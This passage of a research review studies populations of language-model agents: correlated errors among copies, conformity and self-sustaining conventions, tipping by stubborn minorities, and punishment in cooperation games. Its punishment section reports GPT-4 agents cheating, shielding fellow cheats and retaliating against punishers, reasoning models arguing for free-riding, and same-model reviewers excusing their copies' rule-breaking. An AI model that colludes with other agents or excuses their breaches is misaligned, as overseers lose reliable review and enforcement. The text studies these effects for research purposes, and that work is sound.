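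In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured *r* for a mixed panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the panel was no more accurate than its best member. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

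For copies, *r* depends on how random their output is. If they have identical contexts and no randomness, *r* is 1, and a thousand copies give no more information than one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that if copies choose partly at random, a vote among them settles on the model's most common answer. Voting therefore corrects a model's occasional errors but makes its usual errors more likely. If a model gives the right answer to a question 60% of the time, a majority of 100 copies will be right about 97% of the time. If it instead gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority will be wrong just as often.

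Training several models on the same data may not prevent them from making the same errors. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish errors due to chance in training from errors due to the data. Retraining with fresh randomness can help with the first kind, but if the data include nobody from a small group of good job applicants, every model trained on that data may reject that group. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more data will help.

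### The choice of baseline

Judging whether models agree too much requires a baseline for how much they would agree if they were independent. Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their successes are unrelated, both will be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so their results will match on 58%. But suppose half the questions are easy, and each model gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. Each is still 70% accurate overall, and their results are still independent among questions of the same difficulty, but they now match on 70.5% of questions. A baseline that ignored difficulty would wrongly count the additional 12.5 percentage points as excess agreement.

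In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection against Kim and colleagues, among others. They reanalysed both leaderboards with a standard model from educational testing, which estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. On Helm, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

The result also depends on which models are included. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models on Helm, the models' errors seemed unrelated, because the method classed any question they all got wrong as hard. Adding models from other companies showed that some of those questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's models, and the estimated correlation rose. So a dataset of very similar models may lead researchers to underestimate how much the models' errors coincide. Jo and colleagues also prove that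 a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement.

Jo and colleagues found that models in the HuggingFace data fell into two clusters, which they take as evidence of some real monoculture. The clusters seemed to follow the models' origins, such as a common contributor or model family, and not their accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. On Helm, they could not tell whether the models were independent or were too alike for the method to detect their similarity.

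Kohli's results answer part of the objection, because Kohli measured an item's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it, not by how models did on it. Difficulty in this sense explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. With a finer grading of difficulty, between 66% and 87% of the gap remained unexplained, depending on the dataset. Some items may be easy for people but hard for any language model, but that would also be a shared weakness.

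For someone relying on the agents, the reason their errors coincide often doesn't matter. If nine judges are all wrong about an item, their unanimity is misleading whether the cause is common training or a hard question. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy, because replacing one model with another won't help with a question that is hard for all of them. For copies, the two explanations are largely the same, since a question that is hard for the model is hard for every agent that runs on it.

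### When agents need to differ

Copies are good at tasks that reward matching, such as settling on a file name. But agents often need to do different things, for example when they divide up work. Even a norm of taking turns on a shared machine requires one agent to go first while the others wait.

Suppose agents A and B each choose one of two tasks, and each scores 1 point if they choose different tasks and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that A picks the first task and *q* the probability that B does. Each agent's expected score is *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), which changes with *p* at the rate 1 − 2*q* and with *q* at the rate 1 − 2*p*. Each agent learns by changing its own probability in the direction that raises this score.

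If *p* and *q* both start at 0.6, both rates are −0.2, so they fall together to 0.5 and stay there. The agents then choose the same task half the time. If A starts at 0.61 and B at 0.59, the rates are −0.18 for A and −0.22 for B, so B's chance of taking the first task falls faster. The gap keeps growing until A always takes the first task and B always takes the second, and both score a full point every time.

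Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues prove in *The Symmetry Trap* that identical learners with identical starting points get stuck in this way in symmetric games that reward agents for acting differently. They also derive the minimum difference in architecture needed for the agents to stop being stuck, and report experiments, some with language models, that fit the theory. The proof applies to agents that learn by identical updates. Deployed copies usually have fixed weights and choose partly at random, so two of them may pick different tasks by chance and keep to them if they remember their choices.

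Copies are poor at being random. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies rewarded for giving different answers still gave the same one 27% of the time, and copies of one model, Gemma 3 27B, did so 93% of the time. In their written reasoning, the models often sensibly planned to pick something obscure, but copies often thought of the same obscure thing. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy reduced matches by only 2 percentage points. Asking it to list 100 answers and then choose one at random worked better, cutting the rate from 26% to 12% among the models in that test. Pairing different models cut the rate to 8% with no special instructions. An operator who controls all the copies can more simply number them and tell each to take the task with its own number.

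Similarity can also be dangerous in games that reward matching. If a hundred delivery agents all take the fastest route and no road is congested, none of them could do better by changing, but someone who wants to rob them has only one road to watch. *The Clone Game* proves more generally that agents can earn the highest possible payoff, with no reason to change what they do, while one attack works on all of them. It proposes a learning rule that gives agents a bonus for rare actions and gives each agent a private preference. In six simple games, attacks on agents using this rule succeeded 47% of the time on average, compared with 61% under a standard learning rule, and the agents kept 94% of the payoff. The result suggests that some variety may reduce payoffs only slightly, but the agents were simple learning algorithms, not language models.

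### How varied a mixed-model population is

A population with five models may be hardly more varied than one with two if the five make the same mistakes. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) therefore defines a crowd's diversity by how weakly its members' errors correlate rather than by how far apart their estimates are. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest general models made tightly correlated forecasts. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own but the hardest to replace in the best combination, because its forecasts correlated least with the others'.

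Agents may also become more alike by talking. Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions and then revise their answers over two more rounds. On hard multiple-choice questions, the copies agreed almost completely before any discussion. Their first answers to hard arithmetic problems varied more. On these problems, a group of 30 kept the equivalent of about six different answers when each copy reconsidered only its own earlier answer, but fewer than two when the copies read one another's answers. More of the copies that read others' answers switched from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but the group did no better than when its members reconsidered alone. Of the arrangements tested, only mixing three model families raised the limit on the effective number of agents.

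Losing variety may be good when a problem has one right answer, but it is more worrying when the aim is to come up with ideas. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had small groups of agents discuss a research topic and write a proposal, with 50 separate sessions for each of 20 topics. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct ideas in a set. Increasing the groups from three agents to seven raised the average score for a topic only from 3.09 to 3.32. The paper reports that the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, but this is mostly because a nearly constant score was divided by a larger number of agents.

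Group structure mattered more. Groups with a leader produced less varied proposals than groups of equals, possibly because their members tended to agree with one another. In the transcripts, members opened with phrases such as "building on" or "I fully agree" in about 61% of sessions with a leader, and with any form of disagreement in fewer than 1%.

Most of these groups were copies of one model, DeepSeek-V3, but Chen and colleagues also tested groups that combined it with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. On five topics, mixing models raised the score from 2.20 to 2.94 for groups in the role of experts from different fields, but had no clear effect on groups of equals in the role of first-year PhD students. In a larger test on all 20 topics, the mixed student groups scored 3.40, against 2.76 for student groups of DeepSeek-V3 alone. The larger test is probably the better guide, because the smaller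 one had half as many proposals per topic, which tends to lower the score. Neither test included groups made up only of GPT-4o or only of Claude, so some of the gain could be due to one of those models producing more varied ideas than DeepSeek-V3.

Chen and colleagues recommend that agents write down their ideas before seeing anyone else's, but their controlled test with copies of DeepSeek-V3 gives little support for this. When the agents played senior researchers, groups that began by writing separately produced less varied proposals on all 20 topics, with an average score of 2.67 against 3.13 for groups that talked from the start. When the agents played students, writing separately first made almost no difference.

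## Majority-following and the persistence of conventions

Agents that start with different answers often converge once they see one another's answers, and a convention can form the same way without anyone proposing it. Several research groups have measured how strongly language models follow a majority, how long the resulting conventions last, and how many dissenters it takes to overturn them. Nearly all of these groups used single-model populations.

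### How a shared name forms

The naming game described earlier comes from *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), which tested four models from 2023 and 2024 that are now old: Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each agent picks a name from a freshly shuffled list, using its memory of recent interactions and without seeing its partner's choice. The prompt doesn't mention a population, so an agent has a reason to match its current partner but no reason to seek agreement across the population.

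At first most pairs fail to match. Then one name gets slightly ahead by chance, agents that have encountered it become more likely to use it, and the agents soon stop using the others. Populations of every model except Llama 2 agreed within 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed in about as many rounds as groups of 24.

How quickly copies agree also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version with 150 copies of one small model at a time. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B agreed more slowly at higher temperatures because they kept adopting words they had never used before. Copies of Phi-3 14B agreed faster at higher temperatures. At the lowest temperature, they collected up to 34 words each and still had no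 common word after 175,000 interactions. An operator therefore can't assume that making copies less random will help them agree.

### A bias that appears only in the group

If the names were interchangeable, each should win about equally often, but some won much more often than others. When Flint Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, every population settled on A because single agents already overwhelmingly preferred it. But some names also won more often than chance would predict when single agents showed no preference.

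To find out why, the researchers cut the game to two names, Q and M, and followed the choices of Llama 3.1 70B. On its first move, an agent picked M 50.8% of the time in 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. On its second move, it nearly always repeated a name that had just matched and switched after a mismatch, so M's share was still about half. The names stopped being interchangeable on the third move, as two of the possible histories show:

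| First interaction | Second interaction | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | 55% |
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | 85% |

These histories are mirror images, so the two percentages would add up to 100 if the model treated the names alike. Averaged over all the likely histories, M's share on the third move was 56%. From then on, agents playing M matched slightly more often, which led them to play it again, and M usually became the convention.

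Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that the bias emerges from interaction and that testing isolated agents would miss it. A test with an empty memory would miss it, but the 55% and the 85% describe how a single agent responds, so they can be measured by showing one agent the right histories. Interaction supplies those histories and amplifies a preference already in the weights. All copies share that preference, so nothing in a single-model population offsets it. The favoured names differed between models, which leaves open whether the preferences would partly cancel in a mixed population.

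### From 2% to 67%

The researchers next tested how hard it is to overturn a convention. They filled every agent's memory with one name and added a committed minority that always played the other name. In an experiment with people by Centola and colleagues, about a quarter of the group was enough to overturn a convention. Among language models, the share needed ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B to a majority of 67% for Llama 2 70B.

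Much of this range comes from which name the minority is trying to replace. Once a population has settled on the name its model favours, the agents' memories soon almost never lead them to try another. A population that has settled on the disfavoured name keeps experimenting, so a few committed agents find many partners ready to switch. How much harder the favoured name is to replace depends on the model.

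The experimental settings may explain some of the rest. Llama 3's 2% figure comes from a population of 48 agents that each remembered three interactions, and 2% of 48 is about one agent. The other models were tested in populations of 24 agents that each remembered five. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to their human groups, a shorter memory lowers the tipping point, so Llama 3's conventions may look more fragile than they would have under the same settings as the others.

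### Larger groups are more predictable

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the two-name game to much larger groups. An agent that remembers up to five interactions can be in 1,365 memory states. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word in every state, then used those probabilities to simulate thousands of agents. They tested four models and eleven pairs of socially loaded words, and all agents in a population used the same model.

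Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one, and sometimes reversed it. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger populations were also more consistent. For GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the chance of settling on "African" rose with group size:

| Agents | Chance of settling on "African" |
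|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one luck averages out and a slight bias in the model's responses decides it. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. An operator who sees either convention emerge in tests of ten copies may therefore be wrong to expect the same of a thousand. However, large Llama populations often never settled on either word of the pairs "old" and "young" or "less" and "more".

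Populations of different models can settle on different conventions even when single agents of those models have nearly identical preferences. For example, when the choice was between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Flint and colleagues call such gaps between individual and collective preference "collective misalignment", but they say the term does not refer to a conflict with human values.

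### The majority force

Agents in the naming game learn about the group one partner at a time, whereas each agent in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025) sees the whole group's choices at once. At every step, the software picks one agent, shows it a list of all the others with the option each supports, and asks which option it wants to support. The agents have no memory, earn nothing by agreeing, and are not told to agree. The options are meaningless letters, which the software swaps at random to cancel any preference between them. The ten models, all now old, came from the GPT, Claude and Llama families.

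Let *m* be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, so that it runs from −1 to 1. For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent picks the first option was close to

*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β* is the majority force. At *β* = 0, agents ignore the others and choose at random. Near an even split, *β* = 1 has the same effect as copying one other agent at random, and any higher value exaggerates the majority, as in conformist transmission. At *β* = 2, an agent that sees a 75–25 majority joins it 88% of the time.

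When *β* is below 1, no lasting majority forms. Above 1, a majority forms, but some agents may keep dissenting. The group becomes unanimous within a reasonable time only if *β* exceeds about (ln *N*)/2, where *N* is the number of agents. This threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. It depends on *N* because an agent facing a unanimous group goes against it with a probability of about e^(−2*β*), so the group produces about *N*e^(−2*β*) dissenters per round. That number is less than one when *β* is above (ln *N*)/2.

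For most models, *β* fell as the group grew, while the threshold rose. De Marzo and colleagues therefore estimated the largest group of copies of each model that would reach unanimity: about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's *β* was still above the threshold at 1,000 copies, the largest group tested. More capable models generally had higher limits.

The researchers compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain roughly 150 to 300 stable relationships. The comparison is loose because the agents had no relationships and only read a list of votes. The study appeared in *Science Advances* in August 2026. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that it showed a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

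Large groups struggle to agree in this set-up, but in the naming game they usually agree and do so more predictably. The most likely explanation is that naming-game agents consult five past interactions however large the population is, while De Marzo's agents have to read a list that grows with the group.

### Conventions held against the agents' own bias

Most real choices are not between meaningless letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, on 100 pairs of opinions. Most were political, such as open or closed borders, and a few were trivial, such as cats or dogs. Every population was again made up of copies. Agents now had preferences, so the formula needed a bias, *h*:

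*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

An agent with a bias of *h* = 0.3 behaves as if the first option's margin were 0.3 larger than it is.

Groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B that started evenly split always came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 70% started on the disfavoured side, some runs returned to the favoured side and others moved further away. When 90% started on the disfavoured side, almost every run stayed there. Gemma always returned to "renewable energy" when the alternative was "fossil fuels". Llama 3.1 8B always returned to its favoured side, even on the gender pair, where Gemma did not always do so.

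The formula predicts when a group can get stuck. When *m* has stopped changing, the average choice that the formula produces must equal the current *m*:

*m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]

Suppose that *h* is positive but most agents hold the second option, so *m* is negative. The state is stable if a small change in *m* produces a smaller change on the right-hand side, meaning that the slope of the right-hand side is below 1. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh², and tanh equals *m* here, so the slope is *β*(1 − *m*²). It reaches 1 at *m* = −*s*, where *s* = √(1 − 1/*β*). Substituting this value of *m* and solving for *h* gives the largest bias that a majority can hold down:

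*h*c = *s* − artanh(*s*)/*β*

At *β* = 2, *s* is 0.707 and artanh(*s*) is 0.881, so *h*c is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27.

| Majority force *β* | Largest bias a majority can hold down |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.54 |

A group stuck in this way always has a large majority. At *β* = 2, at least 85% of the agents hold the option they would not have chosen if they had started evenly split.

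De Marzo and colleagues checked the boundary on 20 opinion pairs per model, starting each group with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side. Groups below the boundary mostly stayed on that side, and groups above it returned to the favoured one. More than 60% of all pairs were below the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. Larger models in the same family tended to have a higher *β*. The researchers tested the effect of group size on only three models and three pairs. In those tests, *β* did not fall as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, unlike in the 2025 study, and the bias tended to shrink. Large groups may therefore get stuck at least as easily as small ones.

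In the study's title, "misaligned" means only that a group supports the opposite of what it would have settled on from an even start. A group can therefore be misaligned on a choice between cats and dogs, and if a model's own bias is harmful, the misaligned group is the better one. De Marzo and colleagues nonetheless write that a tipped population "would systematically deviate from human values", which follows only if the model's bias matched those values.

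The prompts probably also make agents look more conformist than they would be when doing real work. They give an agent the others' votes and no other information about the question, so it has little else to base its answer on. The S-shaped curve appeared under five wordings of the prompt, but all five gave only the list of votes. The prompts don't describe a game or payoffs, however, so Barrie and Törnberg's objection to the naming game, that models recognise it from their training data, applies less here.

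### Shifts that outlast the agents who caused them

Because a majority can sustain itself, a temporary push can have a lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to 50 ordinary copies of Gemma 3 27B. On the gender question, the ordinary copies switched sides and stayed there after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. On the energy question, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. In both cases, the ordinary agents had no memory and saw only what the others currently supported when updating.

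The same theory gives the number of stubborn agents needed. For a group with *β* = 2 that has settled on one option, it works out as follows:

| Ordinary agents' bias | Stubborn agents needed per 100 ordinary ones |
|---|---|
| 0.2 towards the stubborn agents' option | 4 |
| None | 19 |
| 0.2 towards the current option | 40 |

This tenfold range helps explain why the naming game gave such different tipping points. A small minority is enough to tip a population toward an opinion its model already favors. The predicted tipping points were close to the observed ones across the models and opinion pairs that De Marzo and colleagues tested. They add that a minority can also tip a group by posting more than everyone else, because agents respond to the majority they see, even when it differs from the actual majority.

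### What happens when models are mixed

De Marzo and colleagues did not model mixed populations, but their equation extends to one, and the calculation below is not theirs. Suppose that half the agents run on a model with bias *h*₁ and half on a model with bias *h*₂, and that both models have *β* = 2. The group then settles where

*m* = ½ tanh[2(*m* + *h*₁)] + ½ tanh[2(*m* + *h*₂)]

| Population | Stable values of *m* |
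|---|---|
| Copies with *h* = 0 | 0.96 and −0.96 |
| Half with *h* = 0.8, half with *h* = −0.8 | 0 |
| Half with *h* = 0.3, half with *h* = −0.3 | 0.91 and −0.91 |
| Copies with *h* = 0.1 | 0.97 and −0.93 |
| Half with *h* = 0.1, half with *h* = 0.7 | 0.99 |

The unbiased copies lock in to one of the two options, with 98% of them holding it. When the models have strong opposed biases, the group always ends up evenly split, and 96% of each model's copies hold the option their model favours. Neither a harmful nor a useful convention can take over such a group.

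Mixing prevents lock-in only if the two models disagree strongly. At *β* = 2, an even split is the only stable outcome if the opposed biases are larger than about 0.49. With biases of 0.3 and −0.3, the two biases cancel in the mixed group and either option can still become entrenched. Mixing makes lock-in worse in this case, because copies of either model alone would always return to their favoured option, 0.3 being above the boundary of 0.27.

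Real models also tend to favour the same options. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models had positively correlated biases across the 100 questions, especially pairs from the same family. Mixing models can still change the outcome when their biases differ only in strength. Copies of a model with *h* = 0.1 can get stuck on the option they disfavour, but if copies of a model with *h* = 0.7 replace half of them, the group always returns to the option both models favour.

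No published study seems to have tested mixed models in De Marzo's set-up. The closest is a naming game in *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, October 2026). Each group of 24 agents contained eight copies each of a large, a medium and a small model from one family. Each model had its own meaningless label, which was the only label in its copies' memories at the start. In all seven families tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 5, the group most often settled on the strongest model's label. With two models instead of three, the stronger model's label won between 67% and 83% of the time. When three models of similar size came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, not far from an even chance. In a population of Claude Haiku 4.5 copies that began with empty memories, the winning label varied from run to run.

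Mixing models affected which convention won but did not leave these groups divided. This is consistent with the calculation, because meaningless labels give a model a starting memory that others can overwrite, not a lasting bias. Minegishi and colleagues explain the result by how consistently a model repeats the most common label in its memory. Larger models do this more consistently, so they give up their label more slowly. In a deployment with one strong model and several cheaper ones, most of the conventions may come from the strong model.

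One mixed group of ten agents did stay split in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026). Its Qwen and TinyLlama agents settled on "sol" and its two Yi agents on "vel" in every run, under three different rules for who talks to whom. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) compared single-model and mixed groups directly and found that the single-model groups converged faster and more predictably. Both results fit the idea that different biases slow or block agreement, although neither experiment measured *β* or *h*.

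### When the majority is wrong

An agent that sees only votes can't tell a well-founded majority from an accidental one. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) had agents give a reason with each opinion. They ran 9,600 groups, usually of 32 agents. The agents in each group ran on the same small model but had different personas. On mathematics problems, groups switched from a wrong majority to a correct one more often than the reverse, and agents with the correct answer influenced others most. On political statements, which had no correct answer, discussion often moved groups toward the political right.

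Discussion does not always lead agents to the truth, however. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how agents on eight small open models changed their confidence in a claim after hearing how confident a peer was. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on those measurements, populations of four models came to believe popular falsehoods, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. Each exchange raised confidence slightly, and the increases added up. Changing who talked to whom made little difference. In groups of 12 real agents, it changed the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model made a difference of up to 0.82.

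Stubborn agents also had a different effect in Dhayalkar's simulations from the one De Marzo and colleagues saw. When they made up 10% of the population, they shifted its average confidence by at most 0.15 but often prevented consensus. The lack of consensus may be partly due to how Dhayalkar defines it, since a group counts as agreeing only if the standard deviation of its confidence is below 0.12. The stubborn agents were fixed at 0.95, so if everyone else is at 0.3, the standard deviation is about 0.2. The tasks also differ. Dhayalkar's agents place their confidence on a scale, so they can move a little towards a dissenter without changing sides.

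Anthropic tested whether a group would heed decisive evidence that only some members held. Four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. A majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups running on Claude Mythos 5, and between 17% and 36% of the time in groups running on the other Claude models tested. If all four agents voted at random, the better option would get at least three votes 31% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in pooling the evidence rather than judging it.

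The low scores can't be attributed to the agents being copies, because people often fail at this task in the same way and Anthropic did not report results for mixed groups. Mythos 5's result suggests that groups of more capable models need not be worse at listening to a dissenter, even though larger models follow bare majorities more closely. The scores do not show whether the weaker groups failed because agents kept the decisive facts to themselves or because other agents discounted those facts. Telling agents to report what only they know might help in the first case but would not in the second.

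## Punishment and cooperation: who enforces a norm among copies

An agent gives up nothing by using a shared name, but it gives up time when it runs slow tests before merging code, and capacity when it leaves room on a shared server for others. Punishment can sustain rules that require such sacrifices, but someone has to give up time or resources to punish. The main experiments on this used groups of copies, except for one simulation in which different models competed for users.

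### The second-order free-rider problem

Economists use the public goods game to study rules that an individual gains by breaking. Suppose five agents have 10 points each and can put them into a pool, which the software triples and divides equally among all five. If everyone contributes everything, each agent ends with 30 points. If one agent keeps its points, it ends with 34 and the others end with 24 each.

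Now suppose that some contributors also punish, as in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), where each punisher gives up a small amount to impose a larger fine on every defector. If a punisher gives up 1 point to impose a fine of 3, two punishers bring the defector down to 28 points, less than it would have earned by contributing. But each punisher ends with 23 points, while a second-order free-rider, which contributes but leaves the punishing to others, ends with 24. If agents abandon strategies that earn less, the number of punishers falls. Once only one is left, a defector ends with 31 points, which is more than it would have earned by contributing.

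In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated punishing non-punishers as well as rule-breakers, a remedy that Boyd and Richerson later analysed. As *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* recounts, each of 20 players had a level of boldness (readiness to break the rule) and of vengefulness (readiness to punish), and the traits of high scorers spread. At first, vengeful players made breaking the rule a losing strategy, and boldness fell. But punishing others lowered a player's own score, so vengefulness could then die out and boldness could return. Two of five runs ended with nearly everyone breaking the rule.

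Axelrod then added a metanorm, under which players also punished anyone who let a violation pass. Every run now ended with vengeful players and hardly any violations. This worked because the model used a single number for both a player's readiness to punish violators and its readiness to punish non-punishers. If the two can vary separately, selection erodes the readiness to punish non-punishers.

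### Do shared dispositions help?

Copies seem to escape this problem. Second-order free-riders can spread only if some members punish and others don't, but a developer could train one model to punish and all its copies would have the same disposition. Their weights also stay the same when punishing lowers their scores, so selection cannot remove the disposition.

Selection can still act on instructions. An operator who keeps the prompts of the best-scoring agents and rewrites the rest will tend to remove any prompt that tells an agent to punish. A shared disposition to punish also doesn't determine which copy should act. If twenty copies see the same breach, they may all leave it to the others, or all fine the offender at once.

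A more serious objection is that the weights that lead an agent to break a rule may also lead its copies to excuse the breach. Suppose a model considers skipping the tests justified in 10 situations out of 100, and its agents skip them in exactly those 10. A reviewer running on the same model, with the same information, would excuse all 10 breaches and condemn skipping the tests only in the other 90 situations, where nobody does it. If a different model also excused skipping them in 10 situations, but its choices were unrelated to the first model's, it would excuse only one of the 10 breaches on average. Someone who evaluated the first model on hypothetical breaches picked at random from all 100 situations would find that it condemned 90% of them and wrongly conclude that it was a strict reviewer.

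Real models' judgements are correlated, so a reviewer on another model would probably catch fewer than nine of the ten. The objection is also weaker when a breach comes from an agent's context. If an agent skips the tests because its instructions stress a deadline, a copy with no deadline may not excuse it.

### When punishers are punished

Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024), in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, ran a version of Axelrod's game with seven copies of GPT-4, now an old model. Each agent either took a test, worth about 50 points, or cheated and gained about 30 more. The announced scores showed who had cheated. The agents then took turns to speak, and a speaker could give up 20 points to take 90 off another agent's score.

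Agents punished most often when their prompts gave all of them high boldness and high vengefulness. In two of the ten runs with such groups, almost every agent cheated, and agents that punished cheating were punished because others judged that they were disrupting order. In two more runs, an honest agent punished a cheat and another cheat retaliated. In their written reasoning, the agents described protecting others that used the same strategy. In another two runs, no agent punished another.

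Horiguchi and colleagues call this a type of metanorm, but it protects violations, which makes it the reverse of Axelrod's. The result fits the objection that an agent disposed to cheat is also disposed to excuse cheating. However, the prompts made the agents bold, so the result is weak evidence about dispositions in the weights. The prompts also made the agents vengeful, and vengeful agents in a group of cheats could punish whoever objected.

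The same weights could support opposite norms. In a later experiment, Horiguchi and colleagues described each agent's personality in a few words and, over 40 generations, passed on the personalities that scored well. Cheating was common in one of the five trials and quickly died out in two others.

### The donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether copies could develop a norm of generosity. Twelve agents running on the same model started with 10 units each. In each of twelve rounds, the software paired them at random, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, which received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect the recipient to repay it. The donor saw what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what the agent it gave to had given before that, and so on,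 up to three steps back.

After each game, the richer half of the agents survived. New agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next game. Vallinder and Hughes did five runs of ten generations for each of three models from 2024. They then repeated the experiment with fines, where a donor could spend some units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's.

| Model | Without fines | Share of encounters with a fine | Resources when fines were possible |
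|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cooperation developed in three of five runs | 0.06% | Higher |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Several runs improved, then crashed | 14.29% | Much lower |
| GPT-4o | Resources declined slightly in all runs | 1.65% | Little changed |

Even without fines, agents could punish a stingy recipient by giving it little. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation reduced its donation to any recipient that had just given less than 24%. A donor that does this keeps more units, but it can look stingy to its next partner. Seeing several steps back helps that partner tell justified punishment from stinginess. When Vallinder and Hughes limited agents' view to one step, cooperation increased less among Claude's copies and disappeared among Gemini's.

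The second-order free-rider in this game is an agent that gives generously to everyone, including the stingy. While everyone gives, it earns as much as an agent that discriminates, so indiscriminate giving can become common unnoticed. Stingy agents can then exploit the group.

Claude's 0.06% is about four fines in 7,200 encounters, if it covers all five runs. So few fines are very unlikely to have changed how agents behaved. The higher scores may come from the threat of punishment, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them, or from chance, since results varied widely between runs. Gemini's copies used fines more than 200 times as often and ended up poorer. Copies may share a disposition to punish that is much too strong, with no agent running a different model to moderate it.

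Outcomes also varied between runs of the same model. Cooperation developed in three of the five Claude runs, where first-generation donations averaged between 50% and 54%, but not in the other two, where they averaged 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest a threshold below which cooperation never starts, though five runs are too few to establish one.

Other studies give little reason to expect copies to police one another well. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that an option to punish did not increase cooperation among language-model agents of any size tested, although it does among people. The amount of punishment an agent received hardly predicted how much it gave out in the next round, so the agents did not seem to be retaliating. However, a program converted their free-text decisions into numbers, which may have introduced errors. *Formal Mechanisms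 for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites an earlier experiment with costly sanctions in which traditional models contributed 69–94% to a public good. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, contributed only 27–63% and produced explicit arguments for free-riding.

When agents write their own rules, they may avoid peer punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules to adopt in three environments. In 30 runs, no group proposed that members should give up their own resources to punish one another. They proposed many penalties, but always for an overseer or the system to apply.

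### Does it help if copies start out different?

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compared altruistic, selfish and half-and-half groups of agents sharing a lake. In each round, agents decided how hard to fish, ate a fixed amount, could give up some of their own payoff to punish others, learned from more successful agents and helped set a common catch limit. A group failed when the fish ran out or an agent starved.

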